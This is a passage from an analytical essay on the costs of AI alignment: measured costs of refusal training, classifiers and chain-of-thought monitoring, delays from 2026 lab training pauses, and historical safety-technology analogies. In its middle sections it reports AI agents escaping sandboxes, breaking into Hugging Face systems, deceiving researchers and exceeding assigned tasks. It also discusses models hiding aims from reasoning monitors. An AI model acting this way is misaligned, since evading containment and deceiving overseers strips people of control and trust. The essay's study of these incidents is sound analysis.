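Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In a 2021 experiment described by Ouyang and colleagues, Ngo and others removed documents likely to lead a model to produce harmful phrases. The resulting model wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting language.

Some losses from filtering are intended, and those are not in themselves a tax. If a developer removes material on cyberattacks, the filter is partly meant to make the model worse at hacking. That loss counts as a tax only to the extent that legitimate users, such as people testing their own company's defences, needed the skill, or that the model also gets worse at ordinary programming.

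Anthropic chose a different compromise for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A customer whose harmless request is caught then gets a worse answer instead of none. Suppose this happens to 1% of harmless requests and the weaker model's answers are worth 80% as much. The average loss in value is 0.2%, compared with 1% if the system had refused those requests. But a security engineer whose requests nearly all go to the weaker model loses close to 20%, and may take the work to a competitor.

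### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Refusals and filters mostly protect against users with bad intentions. Monitoring a model's chain of thought can also reveal that the model itself is cheating or deceiving its users. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found such monitoring much more effective in almost every setting than watching only what models do and say.

OpenAI trained a family of models to see what affects the readability of their reasoning. The models' pretraining computation differed by up to about 100 times, and OpenAI compared them at equal levels of ability. A developer running a large model with little reasoning could often switch to a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be almost as capable and its reasoning would be easier to monitor, but it would use more inference computation. OpenAI named this extra computation the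 *monitorability tax*. It gave no single figure, because the amount varies with the models and with how much they reason. The comparison left out the extra time that users wait for answers. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable has other drawbacks that nobody seems to have measured. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI tries never to reward or punish the reasoning itself, since a model might then learn to hide its aims. This gives up a possible way to improve the model. OpenAI also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from customers, mainly to avoid future pressure to make that reasoning look acceptable.

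The monitorability tax will probably rise. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring, partly because newer models can do much more without writing down their reasoning. A developer who insists on written reasoning then has to give up more of what the best models can do.

The table brings together the main measurements. They use different tests and baselines, so the figures do not form a ranking.

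| Technique | Type of cost | Size | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Training computation | Under 2% of pretraining | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
| RLHF, including staff and contractors | Development | 5–20% of GPT-3's cost (a rough guess) | InstructGPT |
| Short refusals | Reasoning accuracy | 63.4% to 32.5% | s1.1-32B |
| Refusals with long reasoning | Reasoning accuracy | 63.4% to 56.3% | s1.1-32B |
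| Refusals in the model's own words | Reasoning accuracy | 57.8% to 42.3–48.7% | s1.1-7B |
| Refusal training that avoids conflicts with reasoning | Average accuracy on five tests | 65.5% to 64.8% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| The same, with harmless prompts added | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful | 4.7% to 22.3% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| First constitutional classifiers | Inference computation | 23.7% more | Claude |
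| First constitutional classifiers | Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38 percentage points more | Claude |
| Their successor | Inference computation | About 1% more | Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Their successor | Refusals of harmless queries | 0.05% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Removing harmful documents from training data | Accuracy in predicting text | Slightly worse | Language models from 2021 |
| Smaller model with longer reasoning | Inference computation and some ability | No single figure | OpenAI test models |

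### Whether the tax can be negative

Some alignment work makes a product better. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3 got a prompt with examples. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when summarising or answering questions about a given text. Leike attributed the preference to usability, since a model that only predicts text isn't trained to help anyone. Bai and colleagues concluded there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

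These comparisons use a weak baseline, a raw text predictor. Even a company with no concern for alignment would train its model to please customers before selling it, and RLHF is a good way to do that. Christiano's example of an unaligned benchmark also learns from people's ratings, so InstructGPT has a good deal in common with the system he wanted a safe alternative to. RLHF could also produce the assistant that books whichever flight earns it the best rating.

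The alignment tax can't be negative when measured against what a developer indifferent to alignment would build, because that developer would also adopt any technique that improves its product. The tax on such a technique is therefore zero.

The claim makes more sense as one about research, because alignment researchers have discovered some of the useful techniques available to developers. Pachocki wrote that concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have generally been closely tied to advances in AI as a whole. He cited RLHF, which was key to early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which work on reasoning made possible. If this continues, developers will adopt some alignment techniques without being required to, but those techniques will also make careless developers' systems more capable.

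A fairer test of the alignment tax compares two models trained to be useful, only one of which is also trained to be safe. Bai and colleagues came close to this test. Their models trained only to be helpful were far easier to lead into harmful behaviour than models trained to be both helpful and harmless, which remained very helpful. But the two aims conflicted. A reward model trained to judge only one did much worse than chance on the other. Larger reward models judged both better, so any performance loss from combining the aims may shrink with size, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to become a gain.

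### Intent, misuse and work that people can't check

Most of these figures measure something narrower than alignment. Huang and colleagues defined safety alignment as teaching a model to refuse harmful questions, and Anthropic's classifiers screen for dangerous content regardless of who or what is behind it. A model that explains how to make a weapon may be doing exactly what its user intends. Refusing aligns the model with its developer's intentions, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would pursue goals of its own.

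InstructGPT is closer to intent alignment, and nearly the opposite of a refusal technique. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Its low alignment tax is therefore evidence that developers can make a model more obedient on everyday tasks with little extra computation or loss of performance, but it doesn't indicate how much of either they would need to make a model safe.

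Pachocki distinguished *goal alignment*, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from *value alignment*, whether it keeps to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He wrote that rewarding good behaviour during training can work very well in the average case, but that it depends on the situations the training covers. In one security incident, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people while doing other things they should have recognised as out of bounds. Covering more situations takes more training and supervision. Nobody can yet say how much value alignment would reduce performance or add to computation because, in Pachocki's view, no laboratory has solved it well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

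RLHF takes little human labor only while people can easily judge the answers. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. If each ranking took five minutes, the full set would take 2,750 hours. If the answers were research plans or large programs, and each ranking took an expert a week, the full set would take 1.3 million hours, or about 660 years of full-time work. Even on InstructGPT's ordinary tasks, contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

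Leike expected developers to turn to AI-assisted evaluation once models took on tasks that people struggle to judge. The debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues suggest that such evaluation can make training slower and more difficult. Those experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could check whether the extra time and effort improved the results. Without known answers, judges may rate a model that has learned to impress them above an honest one, in which case the alignment tax will look low because alignment has failed.

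## How much time alignment takes

A developer that can pay for the extra computation and staff that alignment requires may still not have enough time for it. An aligned system that arrives long after its rivals is too late to be competitive, however good and cheap it is, and spending more often doesn't make it arrive sooner.

### Why money does not always buy time

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike pointed out that the steps of RLHF happen in sequence. For example, developers can't train the reward model until people have compared the main model's answers. Most steps also need some debugging and repetition.

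If *S* is the time that extra staff can't shorten and *P* is the time spent on work that they can share out, a team *n* times as large needs at best

*S* + *P*/*n*.

Suppose alignment takes 30 weeks, and the team spends ten of those weeks waiting for training runs and tests to finish. Ten times the staff would cut the total to 12 weeks, but no amount of hiring would cut it below ten. Repairs are especially hard to speed up, because engineers have to find out why a model misbehaved before they can fix it, and test the fix before they can rely on it.

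Safety reviews can add another wait. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is documentation like the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which set out the evidence that a system is safe. A team could write much of this while other work goes on, but not the parts that depend on how the model behaved in the latest stage of training.

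### Yudkowsky's estimate

Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* claims that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. The 50% figure applies when the careless project takes less than four years, and the two-year figure applies when it takes longer. If the careless project took one year, the careful one would take at least 18 months, and if it took ten years, the careful one would take at least twelve.

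The careful project in this comparison hurries where it can. A project aiming for a 90% chance of success, instead of the 25% Yudkowsky required, would presumably take longer.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was that strict safety demands normally add this much time in other kinds of engineering. A space probe needs an extraordinary amount of testing because nobody can repair it after launch. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, but at 100 times the cost per line. He suggested that surgeons probably take at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would on large plants that they were allowed to kill 10% of the time.

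He also argued that engineers who don't fully understand a system have to strengthen all of it, because they can't tell in advance which part will nearly fail. To protect only the O-rings, the seals that failed on the Space Shuttle, engineers would have had to know that the O-rings were the problem. A careful AI project would likewise take many precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. It would stop and investigate when something strange happened, while a careless project would try patches until the system seemed to work.

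Yudkowsky's last argument drew on an experiment in which students gave best-case and average-case forecasts for their own work. The two sets of forecasts were indistinguishable, and the work usually went slightly worse than even the students' worst case. He concluded that people who expect alignment to add little time are probably making the same mistake. He expected at least one important precaution to take 500% more work than planned, or to require solving a deep problem in AI.

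There are good reasons to doubt the 50% figure. Some of the comparisons measure money instead of time. NASA's software cost a hundred times as much per line, but that does not mean it took a hundred times as long to write, since many reviewers can work at once. The planning argument also applies to the careless project. If both projects take twice as long as expected, the ratio between them stays the same. The argument supports a larger ratio only if people underestimate alignment more than the rest of AI development.

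A company with customers also has commercial reasons to test, secure and monitor its systems, so alignment should add less to its schedule than to the schedule of a project that would otherwise skip all of this work. This objection is weaker if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, because careful developers would then be racing against the one that skips the work.

The 50% figure is a judgement by analogy, because nobody has run two such projects side by side. It seems most plausible for a system that must work safely the first time in conditions nobody can test, and least plausible for a product its developer can correct after release.

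### Nine months, then three

The few published durations are for products of this correctable kind. Leike reported that OpenAI's alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing much of its data and code. Even three months overstates the delay due to alignment, since a company that cared only about sales would have done much the same training to make its model useful.

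Leike warned against expecting the time to keep falling, because more capable models would need new techniques such as AI-assisted evaluation, and the infrastructure to do that well was still being developed. A faster pipeline shows that a developer has become good at a known method, but it is weak evidence of how long an unfamiliar one will take.

Suppose every new alignment method takes nine months on first use and three months on each later use. A developer that can use one method for four generations of models spends 18 months on alignment, or four and a half months per generation. A developer that needs a new method for each generation spends nine months per generation. The average delay therefore depends mostly on how often methods stop working.

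Leike wrote that developers would have to slow or pause AI progress if alignment research could not keep up, which he thought would be very difficult to coordinate. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training because alignment research had not kept up, without waiting for other companies to agree.

### The delays of 2026

The year's first notable delay was at Anthropic. In April, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their software. Ordinary customers waited about two months, until June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Anthropic was mainly worried about people misusing the model's hacking ability, so the delay was time spent on safety but only partly on alignment.

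Security concerns also led the US government to ask OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

OpenAI's later delays had more to do with what its models did by themselves. In July, models it was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra while testing continued. OpenAI released the model about a month later.

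OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the reasons for a wider slowdown. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the slowdown involved a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Some of the work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold while the company studied smaller runs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said that the pause would affect later releases.

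The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, this overhead makes runs take longer. A ten-week run that consisted entirely of monitored inference would take twelve weeks. Real runs also use computation to update the model, so the delay would be shorter.

The next pause began after an incident on September 20. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026) reports that an AI agent assigned to search for information inside a closed test environment got around the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

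Detection took minutes, but the repairs took much longer. OpenAI blocked the route that the agent had used, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments. The agents found further flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had announced the pause on September 25, but its later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the start to September 20, so the pause lasted six to 11 days. OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment training rather than restarting the old one, because the agent had escaped even though the old run already penalised such behaviour.

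OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), but in internal tests it deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited between a few days and two months longer than planned for a better model, depending on the exact dates.

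| Delay | Length | What the developer gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April to June | About two months | General sales of its strongest model |
| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Earlier dates for later releases |
| OpenAI's frontier training and evaluation, late September to October 1 | Six to 11 days | Training time and one run |
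| GPT-6.1 Astra, October to November | Up to two months | A planned release |

These delays apply to particular models and runs, so their sum is not the total delay to OpenAI's research. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### What the delays cost in customers and standing

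There is little sign that OpenAI lost many customers over the August pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in early September people were using Astra so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company turning customers away for lack of computing power loses little immediate revenue by postponing its next model. Existing customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers without interruption during the September pause.

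Anthropic's revenue also held up while Mythos Preview was off general sale. Liu put it at over $11.5 billion for the second quarter, compared with $6.7 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic might have earned substantially more by selling the model to everyone, but the figures show that a company could hold back its strongest model for much of a quarter and still earn far more than a close rival.

OpenAI was in a weaker position when it paused. Its revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, which disappointed some investors, and its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. These cases suggest that commercial pressure does not always prevent costly delays.

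OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google DeepMind launched four in the seven weeks to November 18. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in the October ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. OpenAI may have lost some weeks near the top by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not stay behind for long.

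At least one of OpenAI's rivals had also slowed down. After its own models broke out of test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today. OpenAI might have lost more ground if its competitors had not been having similar trouble.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, which gave it a reason to emphasise that disadvantage.

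Some online commenters suspected instead that "safety" might be a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. People outside the company can't easily tell whether they were right. If they were, OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it appeared to. This suspicion fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI described specific failures in the model's behaviour. Even there, commercial and safety motives overlap, because few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

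Zhang and colleagues estimate from OpenRouter market data that a year's progress multiplies a model's share of usage by about 15. If a delay set back a company's releases by its full length, the company's share would be about 4% lower after six days, 8% lower after 11 days, 10% lower after two weeks and 36% lower after two months. These are proportions of the existing share, so a company with 20% of usage would drop to about 18% after a two-week delay. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a small change in a market growing this fast. The loss from a two-month delay should be much easier to see, but most customers switch more slowly than those on OpenRouter.

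### How the delays compare with developers' leads

Leads between the top companies' products last no longer than many of these delays. First place in Artificial Analysis's ranking changed hands within three weeks in the autumn of 2026. Zhang and colleagues counted more than one rival release every two weeks, which also suggests that leads are short. A two-month delay is therefore long enough for a leading company to lose its place. But public rankings leave out the stronger models that companies have not released, so a company's real lead may be longer or shorter than its products suggest.

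A lead can be much longer in a single skill. In its June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the model's practical advantage at finding them was unclear. If competitors were on the trend line, Anthropic could have withheld the model for two months and still been five months ahead in that skill. But the trend only approximates where competitors were, and one of them might have had a similar model it hadn't released.

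The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A single two-week delay would leave most of that gap, but several two-month delays could close it unless open-weight developers slowed down too.

Suppose a careful developer and one rival sell similar products at the same price, and alignment delays the careful developer by two months. If it started with a one-month lead, it releases its system a month after the rival. If it started six months ahead, it still releases four months before the rival.

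Zhang and colleagues' estimate can turn these positions into market shares. With a lead of *L* months, the careful developer's share of a market with two companies is

15^(*L*/12) / (1 + 15^(*L*/12)).

| Lead before the delay | Lead after the delay | Share before | Share after | Lead if both companies wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | One month behind | 56% | 44% | One month |
| Six months | Four months | 79% | 71% | Six months |

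The careful developer loses 12 percentage points of the market in one case and 8 in the other, so in an ordinary market the same delay does similar damage whether or not it changes who is first. In Kokotajlo's sudden takeoff, where the first system to cross a threshold wins, a developer with a six-month lead loses nothing from the delay, but one with a one-month lead loses the whole market.

A developer rarely knows how long its lead is, because rivals keep their best models private. If its lead could be anything from zero to six months, with every length equally likely, a two-month delay would give it a one-in-three chance of losing first place. If a mandatory waiting period, for instance, delayed the rival by two months as well, the order would not change.

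## Safer but costlier technologies in other industries

Railways, match factories, carmakers, chemical companies and tanker owners could all have used a safer technology that cost more than their usual one, and rules eventually required most of them to use it. If the argument for the competitiveness requirement is right, the safer technology should have stayed rare while it was voluntary, and spread once every competitor had to pay for it.

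### Air brakes on passenger and freight trains

George Westinghouse's air brake, which American railways began using in 1869, let the engineer stop a whole train from the locomotive. Without it, brakemen had to climb along the tops of moving cars and tighten a hand brake on each one. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, found that passenger trains had almost all switched to air brakes by 1877. In 1889, 95% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did.

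No federal law required the brakes on either kind of train, so the difference must have another explanation. Part of it is that many of the people in danger on passenger trains were customers. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) describes newspapers full of lurid pictures of train wrecks, and Americans who refused to travel by rail because of them.

Freight trains were dangerous mainly for brakemen, whose injuries cost the railways little. Aldrich reports in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that around 1900 only about half the families of workers killed in American workplaces recovered anything, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages. A worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200.

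Long freight trains also posed a technical problem. The front cars braked well before the rear ones, which sent violent shocks through the train. Westinghouse solved this only in 1887, after two years of trials, with a valve that applied the brakes along the whole train almost at once. Freight cars also moved constantly between companies, so a railway that fitted brakes to its own cars would send many of them to other lines and receive cars without brakes in exchange. According to Usselman, most railways equipped their freight trains only after they had found ways to act together.

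Companies that could keep the benefit for themselves adopted air brakes sooner. The large western railways had steep mountain routes, where good brakes were more valuable, and common ownership made it easier for them to coordinate. According to notes published by Stanford University, 75–80% of Northern Pacific freight cars had air brakes by 1891, two years before Congress passed a law requiring them.

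### Automatic couplers and the Safety Appliance Act

Joining freight cars injured even more trainmen than braking them. A worker stood between two cars as they met, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. According to McDonald, people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. McChord (1913), in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, counted 433 railway employees killed and 11,277 injured in coupling accidents in 1893.

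An automatic coupler locks when two railway cars meet, and a worker can release it without stepping between them. Less than 8% of railway equipment had one in 1889, according to Webb's *The Economics of Railroad Construction*. McChord's figures put the share at about 23% in 1893, nearly triple the 1889 level, without a federal law. Aldrich attributes the early spread partly to higher productivity. But Congress was holding hearings on a law in 1890, and some railways may have bought couplers because they expected a law to require them.

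Several states had passed their own laws, which McChord thought had made matters worse. The laws of different states led railways to adopt different couplers, and cars with incompatible couplers then ended up in the same train. The railways had opposed regulation through the 1880s because of its cost, but McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that action was needed.

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 gave railways until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and enough power brakes for the engineer to control each train, and set a fine of $100 for each violation. It also removed one of the railways' main defences in court, that an injured worker who knew the equipment was missing had accepted the risk. The act let a railway refuse another company's cars if they lacked the required equipment.

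Compliance took longer than Congress had planned. The Federal Railroad Administration explains that railways could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service during the depression of the 1890s, and regulators moved the deadline to August 1900. The requirement for a "sufficient" number of braked cars was also too vague to enforce. Congress replaced it in 1903 with a minimum of 50% of the cars in a train, and regulators had raised that to 85% by 1910. Inspectors found 312 defective cars per thousand in 1904 and 45 per thousand in 1911.

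By then, all the country's 2.4 million cars and locomotives had automatic couplers. McDonald's figures imply that coupling accidents injured about 49 of every thousand trainmen in 1893 and about 11 in 1901. Deaths also fell, though less steeply.

The equipment cost the railways roughly as much as they had earlier chosen to spend on steel rails. Between 1871 and 1880, they paid more than $80 million extra to buy steel rails instead of iron ones. Steel rails were safer because they broke less often, but railways bought them mainly because they lasted longer and carried heavier trains. Steel covered about 30% of American track by 1880 and 80% by 1890, though no law required it. The railways could evidently afford a large investment in a safer technology when they expected to get the money back.

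It is less clear whether couplers and brakes would also have paid for themselves. McChord argued that the savings were abundant and modern long, heavy trains would have been impossible without the equipment. He had reason to stress this, as a regulator defending his agency's work. Freight trains had also been getting heavier before the brakes spread. Usselman cites calculations that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, but adds that managers in the 1880s did not fully understand the likely economic effects. Some railways may have turned down equipment that would have been profitable because its most obvious benefit went to somebody else.

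### White phosphorus matches

White phosphorus matches strike on almost any surface, but the fumes gave match workers phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed the jawbone. One substitute was the red phosphorus safety match, which is less convenient because it strikes only on a prepared surface. Another substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide, made a match that would strike anywhere, but it cost somewhat more to make and was under patent in the United States.

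European governments tried to make white phosphorus safe to use before they banned it. The measures listed in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) include limits on the amount of phosphorus, special ventilation, dental inspections, mouthwash and regular changes of job. Sweden had such rules from 1870 and made them stricter in 1897. Even so, 27 of about 1,100 workers in its phosphorus match factories developed phosphorus necrosis between 1901 and 1905. Denmark banned white phosphorus matches in 1874, and British investigators writing in 1899 knew of no case there since.

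A company that gave up white phosphorus on its own had to compete with those that kept using it. In 1891, the Salvation Army opened a London factory that made matches with red phosphorus, and about ten years later the leading British producer, Bryant & May, took it over. The takeover is weak evidence that safe matches could not compete, because the factory also paid its workers about twice the usual rate. Bryant & May announced in 1901 that it would stop using white phosphorus, after years of bad publicity and a court case over unreported illness. Some use of white phosphorus continued in Britain until 1910, according to Fischer, 38 years after Finland became the first country to ban it.

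National bans raised the same problem between countries, since foreign factories could still sell the cheaper product. In the Berne Convention of 1906, seven European countries agreed to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Many more joined over the next two decades, including Britain, Japan and India.

The United States did not sign, and its states were in much the same position as the European countries had been. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) found that nearly everyone concerned wanted to abolish the matches but no state wanted to act first. A 1909 study of 15 of the country's 16 match factories found more than 150 cases of the disease, four of them fatal.

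Congress drove white phosphorus matches off the market with a tax of two cents per hundred, which took effect in July 1913. The law also banned imports at once and exports a year later. The Diamond Match Company owned the American patent on the safer sesquisulphide match, so the tax could have given the company a monopoly, but it let its competitors use the patent. A rule that every company must use a safer technology is much easier to accept if every company has access to it.

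The tax did not cover fireworks, and Ward's 1925 investigation found that three of the country's 57 fireworks manufacturers still used white phosphorus, mainly in small noisemakers for children. Some children mistook the noisemakers for sweets, and at least nine died after eating them around the Fourth of July that year. The manufacturers told Ward that they regretted using white phosphorus, but that if one factory stopped making the noisemakers, another would make them. They thought a company was unlikely to stop unless all of them agreed to or the government banned it.

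This is premise 4 of the main argument almost word for word. The people who said it had reason to know the market, but they also had an interest in excusing what they were doing. Even so, their trade association passed a resolution in January 1926 supporting the government's efforts to eliminate white phosphorus, which suggests that they were not using the argument only to keep the product on sale. A large distributor had already stopped handling the toys in 1924, but they stayed on the market. The 54 manufacturers that did not use white phosphorus could not protect children from the three that did. Similarly, if nineteen AI developers are careful and a twentieth is not, the nineteen might not be able to protect anyone from it.

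### Seat belts and airbags

Car buyers seem to have better reasons than freight shippers or match buyers to pay for safety, since they and their families ride in the car. In 1956, Ford built an advertising campaign around safety. Its cars came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard for a small extra charge.

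A small minority of buyers ordered the belts, with published figures ranging from 2% to about 14%. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and Ford soon returned to advertising style and power. People in the car industry took this as proof that safety doesn't sell, but Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955. The sales figures don't show that the campaign drove customers away, only that it didn't attract enough of them to put Ford ahead. That belief may have mattered more than the evidence for it, because for years afterwards it gave other carmakers a reason not to try selling safety.

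Seat belts became standard through law. Wisconsin required them in the front seats of new cars from the 1962 model year, and other states followed. By 1964, American manufacturers were fitting front belts in all their cars rather than building different versions for different states. A federal standard took effect in 1968. Yet in the early 1980s only about one in seven drivers wore a belt, and use rose quickly only after states began to fine people for driving without one. Checking at the factory that every new model has belts is much easier than monitoring whether drivers fasten them.

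General Motors offered airbags in some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976 for a few hundred dollars. It sold only about 10,000, although it had prepared to make far more. Federal regulators proposed, postponed and withdrew requirements for automatic protection until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that they had withdrawn the latest one without good reason. The rule that followed let manufacturers choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened themselves. Chrysler then made driver airbags standard across its American-built cars and advertised them heavily. Many buyers wanted airbags by 1991, when Congress required them in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

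Buyers' preferences had changed over those years as more people heard of crashes that airbags had helped people survive, and the price had fallen as production grew. A technology that customers reject when it is new and expensive may therefore become a selling point later, which gives some hope for alignment techniques whose benefits customers can come to recognise.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

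Each buyer of a product containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) bore only a negligible share of the harm it caused. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects everyone on Earth from ultraviolet light.

Spray cans were the first products to move away from CFCs, partly voluntarily. S. C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and many American consumers stopped buying sprays that contained them. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. The substitutes cost little or nothing extra, because hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs and many products worked well with a pump.

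Substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning could cost several times as much. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, mostly stopped looking for them around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986, it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The rule came before much of the technology, whereas under the competitiveness requirement the technology should come first. If governments had waited until substitutes were as cheap as CFCs, companies would have had little reason to develop them.

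In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country could not easily gain by staying out. A fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the production of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

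Some companies had overestimated the cost. Several electronics manufacturers saved money by finding ways to make circuit boards that did not need cleaning with CFCs. Smugglers still brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, so other countries could detect even secret production.

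### Double-hulled tankers

A double-hulled oil tanker has a second layer of steel a few metres inside the first, so a collision or grounding may break the outer layer without spilling any oil. The second hull adds roughly 10–20% to the cost of building the ship. When a tanker spilled oil, its owners and their insurers paid for part of the damage, but much of the loss fell on fishing towns, wildlife and coastal residents who had no say in the choice of ship. The United States proposed double bottoms for tankers at an international conference in 1978, but other countries rejected the idea as too expensive. In 1990, only a few per cent of the world's tankers had full double hulls.

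In March 1989, the single-hulled *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then required double hulls on new tankers in American waters and phased out most single-hulled ones by 2010, with the last exceptions ending in 2015. The act also covered foreign ships that called at American ports, so American owners could not avoid the requirement by moving their ships to a foreign registry. Foreign owners had to comply if they wanted to deliver oil to the United States, the world's largest importer.

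An international rule requiring double hulls on new tankers followed in 1992, and two major European spills led governments to bring forward the retirement of single-hulled ships. One large market could start the change alone because tankers have to come to its ports. Replacing the existing ships was slow because they were built to last for decades. Software isn't built to last that long, so AI developers could in principle adopt a required technique much faster, though OpenAI's delays in 2026 show that retraining a model also takes time.

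### The miner's safety lamp

Adopting a safer technology is not always enough. In the early nineteenth century, British miners used candles and open lamps, which could ignite the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1815, the chemist Humphry Davy designed a lamp with fine wire gauze around the flame. Methane could burn inside, but the gauze took away so much heat that the flame did not pass through it. Davy declined to patent the lamp, and mines in the north-east of England adopted it within a few years, although it gave less light than a candle.

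Mine owners were willing to adopt the safety lamp without a legal requirement because it let them reach more coal. They could send miners into gassy seams that had been too dangerous to work with candles, and back into old workings to remove the pillars of coal that held up the roof. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that accidents had killed 447 people in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp arrived and 538 in the 18 years after.

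These totals do not prove that the lamp made mining more dangerous. Coal output grew over the same period, and if it grew by more than a fifth, deaths per tonne fell. Lamps also failed when the gauze was damaged or a strong air current blew the flame through it, and some miners opened them to get more light. Still, owners clearly used some of the added safety to work in more dangerous places, so the lamp prevented fewer deaths than it would have if they had kept to the old seams.

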